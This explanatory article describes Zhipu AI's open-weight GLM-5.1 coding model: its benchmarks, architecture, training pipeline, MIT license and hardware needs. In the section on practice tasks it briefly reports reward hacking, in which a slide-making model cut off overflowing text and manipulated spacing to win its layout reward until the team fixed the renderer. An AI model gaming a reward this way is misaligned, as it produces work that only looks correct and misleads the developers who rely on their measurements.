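# GLM-5.1: Zhipu AI's open-weight coding model, its SWE-Bench Pro lead and its eight-hour autonomous runs

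## The release, the company and the terms needed

GLM-5.1 is a large language model, a program that generates text and computer code. Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that uses the name Z.ai abroad, built it mainly for software engineering and released it in April 2026 with open weights, meaning anyone may download the model and run it on their own machines.

TechBriefly dated the release of GLM-5.1 to Tuesday, April 7, in *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026), while CnTechPost reported an announcement on Wednesday, April 8, in *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices*. Both dates are consistent with a single event, since Beijing is twelve hours ahead of New York in April.

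Zhipu said GLM-5.1 scored 58.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which models repair and extend real software. By the company's account, this was the highest score yet, above OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhipu also said the model could work alone on one task for eight hours, planning, writing, testing and correcting. It described the model as open under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. It also said GLM-5.1 was better at coding than GLM-5, the February model that Zhipu had trained further to make it.

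Zhipu has worded the eight-hour claim in more than one way. It wrote "up to 8 hours" on its documentation page, *GLM-5.1*, and called the model the first from China to reach that level. CnTechPost reported that the Wednesday announcement gave the figure as "over eight hours" and called GLM-5.1 the only open-source model able to work that long. The comparison with GLM-5 was as much about endurance as scores. Zhipu wrote on its GitHub page for the series, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, that earlier models tended to apply familiar techniques, gain quickly and then stall however much time they had, whereas GLM-5.1 kept improving over hundreds of rounds. Zhipu ran the demonstrations behind this claim itself, and The Decoder noted in *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* that no independent evaluations existed yet.

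Zhipu raised prices when it released GLM-5.1. CnTechPost put the increase at another 10 percent, based on prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models.

### Zhipu

Zhipu grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group, a laboratory in Tsinghua University's computer science department. Caixin, in *This Trio Is Charting the Course for China's Leading AI Developer* (2026), traced the founding to three people who met there: Tang Jie, now chief scientist, Zhang Peng, the chief executive, and Liu Debing, the chairman. Tang received his doctorate in 2006 and then worked on AMiner, an academic search platform that has served more than 30 million users. The three founded Zhipu in June 2019; Zawya, in *Knowledge Atlas Technology JSC Ltd*, gives June 11 as the date of incorporation. Some accounts also count Li Juanzi, now a non-executive director, among the founders.

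GLM stands for General Language Model, the name of a training method that Tang and colleagues published in 2022. They deleted stretches of text at random and trained a network to fill the gaps piece by piece. Zhipu kept the name for the models that followed and began releasing the main ones under the MIT license in 2025. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, citing national security. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* describes the effect as a ban on buying Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, two standard processors for training and running large models.

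The company was usually called "Zhipu AI" outside China until July 2025, when it adopted "Z.ai" for its international business. It went public as Knowledge Atlas Technology but dropped that name within months. According to its notice to shareholders, *Change of the English Name of the Company and English Stock* (2026), the Hong Kong registrar confirmed the new English name, Z.AI Co., Ltd., on July 8, 2026, and the short name on the stock exchange changed on July 17. The Chinese name and the stock code, 2513, did not change. Documents about GLM-5.1 from the spring of 2026 may therefore use any of the three English names.

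Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026, the date set in HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices*. CGTN (2026) reported that the company raised over HK$4.3 billion, about $558 million, at HK$116.2 a share. The shares opened about 3 percent higher, and Caixin, in *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026), put the company's value that day at roughly HK$55.5 billion, or $7.1 billion. VentureBeat, in *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?*, gave the market capitalization at listing as $52.83 billion, which makes sense only if the figure is in Hong Kong dollars.

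When GLM-5.1 came out, Zhipu was moving from installing and adapting models on customers' own computers to charging customers for using models on its servers. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports that on-premises work still brought in 73.7 percent of revenue in 2025: 50.4 percent from general-purpose models for enterprises, 22.9 percent from automated agents for enterprises, and less than 1 percent from technical services. The other 26.3 percent came from what Zhipu calls its open platform and API (application programming interface), which lets customers' programs send text to its models over the internet. That share rose to 86.5 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

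The platform business includes the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription that Zhipu launched in 2025. It lets programmers use GLM models in their coding tools for a fixed fee. By the time of the annual results it had over 242,000 paying developers, and subscribers were the first to get GLM-5.1.

### Terms

A token is the unit of text that a model takes in and produces. It is often a short word, but it can also be part of a longer word, a bracket or a run of spaces in code. For example, "unbelievable" might split into "un", "believ" and "able", depending on the model's vocabulary. Companies charge by the token, usually more for output than for input. VentureBeat listed GLM-5.1 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens.

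The context window is the most text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. GLM-5.1's window holds about 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 English words at the usual estimate of three-quarters of a word per token. That is longer than most novels but shorter than the code of many commercial products, so a model working on a large product has to open files a few at a time. Its own output and the results of its actions also take up room, so a long session can fill the window. The surrounding software must then drop or condense older material.

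Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. A model has open weights if anyone may download them. GLM-5.1's weights are on Hugging Face and ModelScope, two sites for sharing models, and a company with enough hardware can run them with free programs such as vLLM and SGLang. A closed model such as Claude Opus 4.6 is available to customers only as a service, and its developer keeps the weights. Zhipu also released a closed model in March 2026, GLM-5-Turbo, which is a faster relative of GLM-5. Zhipu and much of the press call GLM-5.1 "open source", but under stricter definitions that term applies only to releases that also include the training data and code.

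An agent is a model that works in a loop, taking a step, reading the result and choosing the next step. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* contrasts chat, where the task ends after one response, with agents, which carry out a chain of steps and deal with failures along the way. For example, if a user reports that a shop's website adds tax twice, a chat model can suggest a likely cause, while an agent can search the code for the tax calculation, change it, run the shop's tests and revise the change if a test fails.

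Each of those actions is a tool call. The model produces only text, so it requests an action, such as opening a file, replacing lines or running a command, by writing the tool's name and the details in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context window for the model to use in its next step. An iteration is a much larger unit than a tool call. It is a round in which an agent changes a piece of work, submits it and gets a measurement back. In one of Zhipu's demonstrations, GLM-5.1 went through 655 iterations and over 6,000 tool calls, or about nine calls per iteration.

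The harness is the software that carries out the requests. It supplies the tools and standing instructions, controls what happens when the context window fills up, and limits the time or number of steps. One example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which users can connect to GLM-5.1 instead of Anthropic's own models. An agent's benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, VentureBeat reported that GLM-5.1 scored 63.5 in a harness called Terminus-2 and 66.5 in Claude Code.

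Coding benchmarks of the SWE-Bench type score agents by running hidden tests, which the agent has not seen. SWE-Bench Pro comes from Scale AI, a US company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. AlgeriaTech's *The Open-Source Coding Ceiling Just Moved* describes each task as a full repository, meaning all the files of a software project, and a real issue from that project. The agent edits the code until it stops on its own or reaches a limit. The evaluators then apply its changes, called a "patch", to a clean copy of the project and run the hidden tests. Tests that failed on the old code should now pass, as a sign that the agent has fixed the problem, and tests that passed before must still pass, as a sign that the patch has not broken something else.

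Suppose the issue describes a date function that crashes on February 29. A patch will pass if it returns the right date on that day and changes nothing else. It will fail if it prevents the crash by returning an empty value and the hidden tests check for the date, or if it handles leap years correctly but breaks the time zone handling that another test covers. Tasks earn no partial credit, and the score is the percentage solved, so an agent that solves 366 of the 731 tasks in the original public set of SWE-Bench Pro scores 50.1%.

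### From GLM-5 to GLM-5.3

GLM-5.1 was Zhipu's newest flagship for only ten weeks after its open release. The main dates, all in 2026, are these:

- **February 11:** Zhipu released GLM-5, the model from which it made GLM-5.1. Hugging Face gives this date, and SemiAnalysis, in *GLM-5.1*, found that the online repository for the weights dates from the same day. Some references have February 12.
- **Late March:** Subscribers got access to GLM-5.1. The weights were not yet public.
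- **April 7–8:** Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.1 under the MIT license and raised its prices.
- **June 16:** GLM-5.2 followed, also under the MIT license. The Beijing Municipal Government, in *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026), gave its context window as up to 1 million tokens, about five times that of GLM-5.1.
- **August 14:** Zhipu released GLM-5.3 as a service and promised the weights two weeks later, after a safety evaluation, according to iFeng's *智谱正式发布GLM-5.3* (2026). Zhipu kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and changed only the post-training, the stage that comes after a model's first large pass over text. The weights are now on Hugging Face, where the license entry on the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, reads "glm-5.3" and no longer MIT.

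## February 2026: GLM-5, the model beneath GLM-5.1

GLM-5.1 and GLM-5 have the same architecture. Zhipu published a configuration file with each model, listing the number of layers, their widths and similar settings, and SemiAnalysis found the two files identical apart from the version number of a software library. Zhipu did not write a separate paper for GLM-5.1, and on the model card, *GLM-5.1*, it asks researchers to cite the GLM-5 technical report, *GLM-5: from Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026), which it wrote with Tsinghua University. The report's description of the architecture therefore applies to both models, but its description of training covers only GLM-5.

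### Growth from GLM-4.5

GLM-5 is about twice the size of GLM-4.5, an earlier Zhipu flagship. Zhipu's model card on Hugging Face lists 744 billion parameters, up from 355 billion, and 28.5 trillion training tokens, up from 23 trillion. The active parameters, those used to process any one token, rose only from 32 billion to 40 billion, so GLM-5 does about a quarter more arithmetic per token than GLM-4.5.

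This is possible because both models are mixtures of experts. Most of their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them, plus one that every token shares. GLM-4.5 had 160 selectable experts in each of 89 layers. GLM-5 has 256 in each of 75 layers, and each expert is about 60 percent larger. Zhipu reduced the number of layers to cut the traffic between chips that hold different experts.

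Of the 28.5 trillion tokens, 27 trillion went into pre-training on web pages, code, mathematics and science. Zhipu used the rest for what it calls mid-training, which extended the context window in three steps, with 1 trillion tokens at a length of 32,000, 500 billion at 128,000 and 50 billion at 200,000. Much of the mid-training data was software work. Zhipu collected about 10 million issues, each paired with the pull request (a proposed code change) that answered it, and joined these pairs with the relevant source files into single training sequences. After filtering, the pairs came to about 160 billion tokens.

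The GLM-5 team tested the base model before any post-training, and the results reflect the emphasis on code. GLM-5 scored 87.0 on EvalPlus, a set of short programming problems, against 78.1 for the smaller GLM-4.5. It did worse than GLM-4.5 on two mathematics tests, scoring 68.8 against 79.4 on GSM8K and 56.4 against 61.0 on MATH, and the team did not explain the drop.

### One token's path through the network

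Suppose the model is processing a line of Python. A copy of GLM-5's configuration file on Hugging Face gives a vocabulary of 154,880 tokens, and the network begins by looking up the current token in a table and replacing it with a list of 6,144 numbers. That list then passes through 78 layers, each of which modifies it. (The GLM-5 team wrote of 80 layers in the text of its report, but its own table of the architecture adds up to 78, as the configuration file does.)

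Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, such as where the code defined a variable. The second, a feed-forward network, works on the token's own list of numbers. In the first three layers this network is dense, so every token uses all of it. In the other 75, a small component called a router scores each of the 256 experts for the token, and only the eight highest-scoring experts run. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score, and adds the shared expert's output. Each of these layers routes every token separately, so a bracket and a variable name on the same line may go through different experts.

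After the last layer, another table turns the 6,144 numbers into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the software uses those scores to pick the next token.

### 744 billion or 754 billion parameters

Zhipu says GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 each have 744 billion parameters, but NVIDIA (2026) lists GLM-5.1 at 754 billion. SemiAnalysis counted the numbers stored in the published files and got 753,864,139,008 for each model.

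The configuration file contains enough to work out where the parameters are. An expert consists of three matrices of 6,144 by 2,048 numbers, so it has 3 × 6,144 × 2,048 parameters, or about 37.7 million. With 257 experts in each of 75 layers, the experts hold about 728 billion, almost the whole model. The other parts follow in the same way:

| Part of the network | Stored (billions) | Used for one token (billions) |
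|---|---|---|
| Experts in 75 layers | 727.6 | 25.5 |
| Attention in 78 layers | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Feed-forward networks in the first 3 layers | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Vocabulary tables for input and output | 1.9 | not counted |
| Total | 743.9 | 39.9 |

These sums match Zhipu's figures of 744 billion and 40 billion. Hugging Face hosts a cut-down copy of the model for engineers, *GLM-5.1-6layer*, which shows that the missing 10 billion parameters are in an extra layer after the 78th. That layer has its own attention, its own router, a full set of 257 experts and a matrix that combines its two inputs, for a total of 9.95 billion parameters. Adding it to the unrounded total in the table gives 753,864,139,008, exactly SemiAnalysis's count.

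Zhipu has not said that its 744 billion figure leaves out the extra layer; this is inferred from the arithmetic. But according to a note in Zhipu's technical report, the parameter counts include the extra layer and exclude the vocabulary tables, which would give about 752 billion. The note is probably a mistake.

The extra layer predicts tokens beyond the next one, which speeds up output. It drafts several tokens with little compute, and the main network checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose designs GLM-5 borrows from, trained one such layer to predict one step further ahead but used it for two, which made the second prediction less reliable. The GLM-5 team trained three prediction steps that share one set of weights. With four-step drafts on the team's private prompts, GLM-5 averaged 2.76 tokens per pass, against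 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Compressed attention

Attention needs more memory as a session gets longer. Every layer stores a record of each token for use in processing later ones, and an agent that has read dozens of files has accumulated many tokens. GLM-5 uses multi-head latent attention, another DeepSeek design, which compresses each record to 576 numbers, compared with 2,048 for grouped-query attention, the alternative the GLM-5 team tested it against.

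At first the compression made the model worse. In the team's trial, the score on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, fell from 53.3 to 48.9, and the score on the coding test HumanEval fell from 38.5 to 33.5. The team traced the problem to the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights during training. An attention layer contains many "heads" that work in parallel, and the optimizer had been treating their weights as one large matrix. When the team split the matrix so that each head's weights could change at their own pace, the scores rose to 51.8 and 36.7. The team described this as matching the uncompressed design, although both scores were still more than a point lower. The team also made the heads wider and cut their number by a third, which reduced the computation needed to generate text with little effect on the scores.

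### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

Compression makes each record smaller, but ordinary attention still compares every new token with all the earlier ones. If the text becomes twice as long, the comparisons needed to process it roughly quadruple. GLM-5 avoids most of this work with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, or DSA, which picks out the earlier tokens worth reading. For each new token, every layer does the following:

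1. A small component called the indexer computes 32 short queries, each a list of 128 numbers. For every earlier token it has already stored a key of the same length.
2. The indexer compares the queries with each key and combines the results into one relevance score per earlier token.
3. It keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
4. Full attention, with its 64 larger heads, reads only those 2,048.

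At a full context of 200,000 tokens, the compute-heavy step therefore covers about 1 percent of the text. When an agent writes a call to a function it read an hour ago, this layer can use the function's definition only if the indexer ranks those lines among the top 2,048 tokens. The indexer makes a new selection for each token, so a definition missed at one step can still be used at the next.

DSA reduces the computation for full attention, which now grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. The indexer still scores every earlier token, so its computation grows with the square. Based on the dimensions in the configuration file, scoring an earlier token takes about an eighth of the multiplications needed to read it with full attention. At 200,000 tokens, the indexer therefore does most of the remaining attention arithmetic, which helps explain why Zhipu later had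 groups of four layers share one indexer in GLM-5.2. DSA does not change the experts' computation or reduce memory use, because any earlier token might be selected and the model must keep the records for all of them. According to the GLM-5 team, DSA cuts total attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 for long sequences.

NVIDIA's model card for GLM-5.1 expands DSA as "Dense-Sparse-Alternating", but that doesn't match the published files, in which every layer has an indexer. Hugging Face saw Zhipu's adoption of DSA as a strong sign that DeepSeek still led in model architecture.

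### Tests of DSA and its rivals

Zhipu converted GLM-5 to DSA after mid-training, beginning with a warm-up of 1,000 steps, or about 2.8 billion tokens. It then trained the model with sparse attention switched on for another 20 billion tokens, compared with the 943.7 billion DeepSeek used for V3.2. The team tested the converted base model against the original on four tests at 128,000 tokens. Both scored 100 on the easiest, which involves finding planted facts in a long text. The converted model scored higher on a harder version of that test (97.0 against 95.5) and on SQuAD, a question-answering test (86.0 against 79.7), but lower on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different places (63.0 against 66.3).

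The team also tried cheaper forms of attention on smaller models. One was the sliding window, which lets a token see only its recent neighbors. Another was linear attention, which folds all the earlier text into a running summary of fixed size. Gated DeltaNet is an existing method of that kind, and SimpleGDN is the team's own simplification of it. The table gives scores on RULER, a test of retrieving and tracking information in long texts, at 128,000 tokens:

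| Method | Score | Change from full attention |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window in every second layer | 44.93 | −30.35 |
| Sliding window in layers chosen by a search | 69.59 | −5.69 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 64.00 | −11.28 |
| SimpleGDN | 67.03 | −8.25 |
| DSA after training only the indexer | 71.35 | −7.86 |
| DSA after training the whole model | 78.86 | −0.35 |

The comparison favors DSA, but it was not controlled. The team tested the first four methods on GLM-9B, with 190 billion tokens of further training, and DSA on GLM-4.7-Flash, with 150 billion. Those four methods also replaced full attention in only half of the layers, while DSA applied to all layers.

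The team called DSA "lossless by construction" on the grounds that it discards no long-range connections, but this seems too strong. Each step ignores all tokens outside the top 2,048, and the 7.86-point loss with a briefly trained indexer shows that poor selection hurts performance. The results do support the claim that, after enough training, the indexer selects well enough to keep the loss small.

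### Post-training: from examples to reinforcement learning

Turning GLM-5 from a base model, which continues text, into an agent took several further stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. The examples covered conversation, reasoning, coding and tool use, in sequences of up to 202,752 tokens. Some showed agents making mistakes and then correcting them. The GLM-5 team left the mistakes in the text but excluded them from the training signal, so that the model would learn the correction without learning to repeat the mistake.

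GLM-5 also learned here to reason before each tool call and, in coding sessions, to keep its earlier reasoning in the context window. Without that reasoning, an agent that concluded early in a session that a bug was in the database code would have to work that out again later.

The next stage was reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, in which the model produces its own answers, an automatic judge marks them right or wrong, and training makes the better answers more likely. GLM-5 wrote 32 answers to each problem. Zhipu used a method called GRPO, which calculates an answer's credit as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If eight of the 32 are right, each right answer gets a credit of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 32 are right, or all wrong, every answer gets zero credit and the model learns nothing. Zhipu therefore chose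 problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could.

During reinforcement learning, the software that generates answers and the software that updates the weights compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The team ignored tokens whose two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two. DSA made this mismatch worse, because the common fast routines for picking the top 2,048 tokens can return different selections from the same scores. With those routines, the model's performance collapsed after a few training steps. The team switched to a slower routine that always returns the same selection from the same scores, and it froze the indexer's weights throughout this stage.

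### slime and asynchronous reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for agents came next, which created a scheduling problem. A model may answer a mathematics question in a minute, but an agent repairing a program may need hours to read, edit and test code. If training waits for every attempt in a batch to finish, most of the chips sit idle until the slowest attempt is done.

Zhipu therefore ran the two halves of the process separately, using a system called slime. One group of chips generates attempts continuously. Whenever enough attempts have finished, a second group uses them to update the model, and every few updates it sends the new weights back to the first group. A central program distributes the work among different kinds of task and can keep more than 1,000 attempts running at once. Zhipu's model card presents slime as new, but according to the technical report, the company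 was already using it for GLM-4.5. For GLM-5, Zhipu separated the two halves further.

slime also shortens the slowest attempts. It generates text with 8-bit numbers, which are quicker to process, and uses the extra prediction layer to draft tokens. Reading a long history and writing new tokens happen on separate chips, so that one agent's 100,000-token history does not hold up another agent's output. When a server stops sending its regular signal, the system removes it and directs retries to the others.

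This approach leaves some of the training data out of date. An attempt may begin under one version of the model and end several versions later, so it can include tokens that the current model would no longer generate. Reinforcement learning can become unstable on such "off-policy" data. The standard correction requires the exact probability that the older version gave each token, and computing it afterward would mean storing a long series of old models.

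The GLM-5 team instead saved each token's probability at the moment of generation. During training it computes the ratio

r = (probability under the current model) / (probability when generated)

and uses r as a weight on what the model learns from that token. If r falls outside a fixed range around 1, the token has no effect. A token that had a probability of 0.20 when generated and has 0.22 now gets a weight of 1.1, while one that has gone from 0.20 to 0.60 has a ratio of 3 and would probably drop out. (The team did not publish the limits it used for agents.) This is an approximation, and the team accepted some bias in exchange for not keeping old models.

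Three further measures protect the data:

- **Exact tokens:** The same text can split into tokens in more than one way. slime records the tokens the model actually produced, because splitting the text again could assign credit to the wrong ones.
- **Age limit:** The system discards an attempt if the oldest model version that worked on it is too far behind the current one.
- **Crashes:** If a test environment fails for reasons unrelated to the model, that attempt does not count as a failure. The system fills the gap by repeating valid attempts at the same problem, or drops the whole group if too few are valid.

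The team reported that these reinforcement-learning methods made training faster and more stable, but it didn't publish scores with and without each one, so there is much less evidence for them than for DSA.

### The practice tasks

To give GLM-5 practice as an agent, Zhipu built more than 10,000 software environments from real issues in thousands of code repositories, covering nine programming languages. For each one, an automatic process installed the project, ran its tests and identified which tests a correct fix had to pass, using the same rule as SWE-Bench Pro. GLM-5 therefore practiced the format of such benchmarks extensively, though this does not mean it had seen their tasks. Zhipu added thousands of command-line tasks, many written by other AI agents, and search questions built from more than two million web pages.

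Zhipu trained a version of GLM-5 to make presentation slides, using a program to reward tidy layout. The model learned to exploit the reward by cutting off text that did not fit and manipulating the spacing, so the team changed the rendering software to prevent this. The share of pages with the required 16:9 shape rose from 40 to 92 percent, and people comparing the slides preferred GLM-5's to GLM-4.5's 67.5 percent of the time.

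The last round of reinforcement learning covered general use, including factual accuracy, tone, writing and translation. Zhipu set the rewards using fixed rules and two kinds of AI judge. It also used human-written answers as examples of style, because training only on machine-written text had tended to make the output wordy and formulaic.

Each training stage can erode what the model learned in earlier ones. To recover what was lost, Zhipu finished with distillation, using versions of the model saved after earlier stages as teachers. GLM-5 generated answers to problems from those stages, and training raised the probability of each token that the teacher gave a higher probability than GLM-5 did, and lowered it when the teacher's probability was lower. This works with one answer per problem because the teacher's probabilities replace the comparison within a group of answers.

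### Where GLM-5 fell short

The main weakness the GLM-5 team found was in long tasks. It built a test from real pull requests containing several commits, or saved changes, and had the agent make them in order, each on top of its own earlier work. GLM-5 completed 52.3 percent of the steps, compared with 43.0 percent for GLM-4.7 and 61.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. On a set of single backend tasks, GLM-5 had nearly matched Claude, scoring 25.8 percent against 26.9 percent. The team attributed this to compounding errors, since a poor edit in one step can break the tests in a later one unnoticed. It said progress was needed in consistency over long contexts and self-correction over long tasks, and Zhipu claimed to have improved both in GLM-5.1.

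The team found that accuracy on web research tasks dropped substantially when the context grew beyond about 100,000 tokens, half of what GLM-5 can hold. Replacing older tool results with a short placeholder and keeping only the last five rounds in full raised the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, from 55.3 to 62.0 percent.

On SWE-bench Verified, an older public test of code repair, GLM-5 scored 77.8 to GLM-4.7's 73.8. On SWE-rebench, which keeps collecting fresh issues so that models cannot have trained on them, the January 2026 scores were 42.1 and 41.3, a difference well within the margin of error. When each model had five attempts per task, GLM-5 solved fewer tasks than GLM-4.7, 50.0 percent against 56.3. The team took the SWE-rebench result as evidence that GLM-5 generalizes to new problems, which it is, but the result gives little sign of progress since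 GLM-4.7.

### The further training that made GLM-5.1

Zhipu has disclosed very little about how it developed GLM-5.1 from GLM-5. Its repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists both models at the same size and links only to the February report. NVIDIA's *GLM-5 / GLM-5.1 (MoE + DSA)* describes GLM-5.1 as the same architecture "with updated weights". NVIDIA's model card lists the training data's size, collection method and labeling method as "Undisclosed".

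On its GLM-5.1 pages, Zhipu mostly describes how the model behaves in long sessions and does not explain what training produced that behavior. It has not published the number of additional tokens, the tasks, the rewards, the length of the practice sessions or the computing power used. It also has not said whether it went back to mid-training or changed only the post-training.

The second possibility seems more likely. Subscribers got GLM-5.1 about six weeks after GLM-5's release, which left little time for another large pass over text, and slime was designed to make repeated rounds of post-training more efficient. A natural guess is that Zhipu gave the model longer tasks and rewarded it for continuing to improve, but Zhipu has published nothing that confirms this. Outsiders can download the weights and measure how the model behaves, but they cannot repeat the training or check which part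 of it, if any, made GLM-5.1 better at long tasks.

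## The April release: license, weights and Huawei chips

Zhipu opened GLM-5.1 to subscribers of its GLM Coding Plan on March 27, 2026, and published the weights on April 7. Until then, the model ran only on Zhipu's servers. ShiZhen AI reported in *GLM-5.1 Now Open to All* that every subscription tier had access, including the $10-a-month Lite tier, but that subscribers had to switch manually because GLM-4.7 was still the default. WhyOps explained that Claude Code users had to edit a settings file to switch.

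Zhipu published a coding comparison with the preview, using Claude Code as the harness. GLM-5.1 scored 45.3, Claude Opus 4.6 47.9 and GLM-5 35.4. Digital Applied's *Zhipu GLM-5.1* (2026) presents this as 94.6 percent of Claude's score and a 28 percent gain over GLM-5. Build Fast with AI's *GLM-5.1 Review* (2026) calls the test an internal evaluation, while ShiZhen AI describes it as 113 real programming tasks from SWE-bench.

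If there were 113 tasks, Claude's lead over GLM-5.1 was about three tasks, and GLM-5.1's gain over GLM-5 was about eleven. A score near 45 percent on so few tasks has a standard error of almost five points, which is too large to tell whether Claude was better than GLM-5.1, and even the gain over GLM-5 is only suggestive. The scores also don't quite fit a single run, because 40 of 113 tasks gives 35.4 percent but no whole number of tasks gives 45.3 or 47.9. Zhipu may have averaged several runs or used another scoring method. The 58.4 it reported in April is from a different test, SWE-Bench Pro, so it doesn't show that the model improved after scoring 45.3.

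### The MIT license

The MIT license lets anyone use, copy, change, publish, sublicense and sell the licensed material. Anyone who passes on all or a substantial part of it must include the copyright notice and the license text. The license disclaims all warranties, so a company whose product fails because of GLM-5.1 has no claim against Zhipu under the license.

These terms are generous even for open-weight models. A company could train GLM-5.1 further on its own code, rename the result, sell it and keep its changes secret. It would have to include Zhipu's notice with any copy it distributed, but not if customers only used the model over the internet. The license doesn't limit the number of users or prohibit any kind of use.

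The MIT license applies to the weights, and a company that hosts them can add terms for its service. For example, NVIDIA's *z-ai / glm5.1* lists the MIT license as additional information, but NVIDIA's trial terms govern the service.

Zhipu has not published the recipe for GLM-5.1 or the training data for either model, so outsiders can't search the data for benchmark tasks. They can still adapt the finished model. Zhipu recommends using slime, its own reinforcement-learning system, or ms-swift for this on its GitHub page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*.

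The published files for GLM-5.1 include a different chat template from GLM-5's. The template arranges instructions, messages and tool results into the text the model reads. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of open models, explained in its guide, *GLM-5.1*, that the new template can leave a tool's description out of the opening instructions and supply it later in a tool result. This saves room in the context window for an agent with dozens of tools.

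Zhipu has not released weights for GLM-5-Turbo, the faster model it launched in March. Coding Plan subscribers could choose Turbo alongside GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, but the download table on GitHub does not include it. Customers therefore cannot run Turbo on their own machines or keep using it if Zhipu withdraws it. The hosting company Doubleword retired GLM-5.1 on October 30, 2026, and its page, *GLM-5.1*, now recommends GLM-5.3. Users can still find another host for GLM-5.1 or run the weights themselves.

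### Memory needed to run GLM-5.1

The weights take up about 1.51 terabytes (TB) in their original form, because each of the roughly 754 billion stored parameters is a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. The developer Simon Willison's post on the release, summarized in *GLM-5.1*, gives the same size for the Hugging Face download. Unsloth's guide gives 1.65 TB, about 9 percent more than the parameter count implies, and does not explain the difference.

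Storing each parameter with fewer bits, a method called quantization, reduces the size at some risk to accuracy. Zhipu publishes an 8-bit version itself, and others have made smaller ones. In the table, the first three sizes follow from the parameter count, and the last two are Unsloth's:

| Version | Weights | Average bits per parameter | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,508 GB | 16 | Two servers with eight Nvidia H200s each |
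| 8-bit | 754 GB | 8 | One server with eight H200s |
| 4-bit experts, 8-bit elsewhere | about 385 GB | 4.1 | One Huawei server with eight 64 GB chips |
| Unsloth "2-bit" | 236 GB | 2.5 | A Mac with 256 GB of memory |
| Unsloth "1-bit" | 200 GB | 2.1 | A computer with 220 GB of memory |

A figure of 361 GB has also circulated for a 4-bit version. Storing every parameter at 4 bits would take 377 GB, so 361 GB is too small unless it is in binary gigabytes, which are about 7 percent larger than decimal ones. It would then equal 388 decimal GB, about right for a version that keeps some parts at 8 bits. Unsloth's labels are also approximate. Its "1-bit" version averages more than two bits per parameter because it keeps the most important layers at 8 or 16 bits.

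Quantized versions may not match the scores Zhipu reported. Unsloth recommends the 2-bit version as a balance between size and accuracy, but the benchmark table in its guide repeats Zhipu's results and has no scores for the quantized versions.

A server also needs memory for the text it is working on, which can limit the length of a session. Based on the dimensions in GLM-5's configuration file, the attention records for a full session of about 200,000 tokens take up roughly 22 GB at 16 bits. vLLM's *GLM-5/GLM-5.1*, a guide for Huawei servers, gives sample settings for the Atlas 800 A3, which has 16 chips with 64 GB each. The 8-bit model fits on one such server, but the sample settings limit the context to 40,960 tokens, about a fifth of what GLM-5.1 can handle. The limit for the 4-bit version is 200,000 tokens.

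The likely reason is that each chip keeps its own copy of the session's records. The 8-bit weights leave only about 17 GB free on each chip, too little for a full session, while the 4-bit weights leave about 40 GB. An agent working for hours on the 8-bit server would have to drop or condense its history much more often than it would on Zhipu's service.

### Who can host it

The main programs for serving GLM-5.1 are vLLM and SGLang, which split the model across many chips and handle requests from many users at once. On a personal computer, people are more likely to use llama.cpp, which can keep most of the experts in ordinary memory and use a graphics card for the rest. Unsloth says its 236 GB version works well with one 24 GB graphics card and 256 GB of memory.

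In February, Hugging Face gave eight H200s or H20s as the minimum for the 8-bit version of GLM-5, and GLM-5.1 is the same size. The 8-bit weights take up 754 GB. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory, which leaves ample room for users' sessions. Eight standard 96 GB H20s have 768 GB, which leaves only 14 GB, so in practice a host would need the larger H20. Eight H100s have 640 GB, which is too little to hold the weights.

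Cloud companies, large businesses and well-equipped universities can therefore host GLM-5.1 at close to full quality, and an enthusiast can run a heavily compressed copy for one user. Hugging Face called GLM-5 "an API model for 99% of users", meaning that almost everyone would pay someone else to run it. The same is true of GLM-5.1, so for most developers the practical benefit of open weights is a choice of hosts.

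### Chinese chips

Hosts in China can also use domestic chips. Zhipu wrote in the GLM-5 technical report that it had adapted the model to seven Chinese chip platforms from the first day: Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. In February, DIGITIMES reported the same list and Zhipu's claim that GLM-5 was highly compatible with all seven. Most of this work carried over to GLM-5.1 because it has the same architecture, and vLLM's guide has one procedure for both models.

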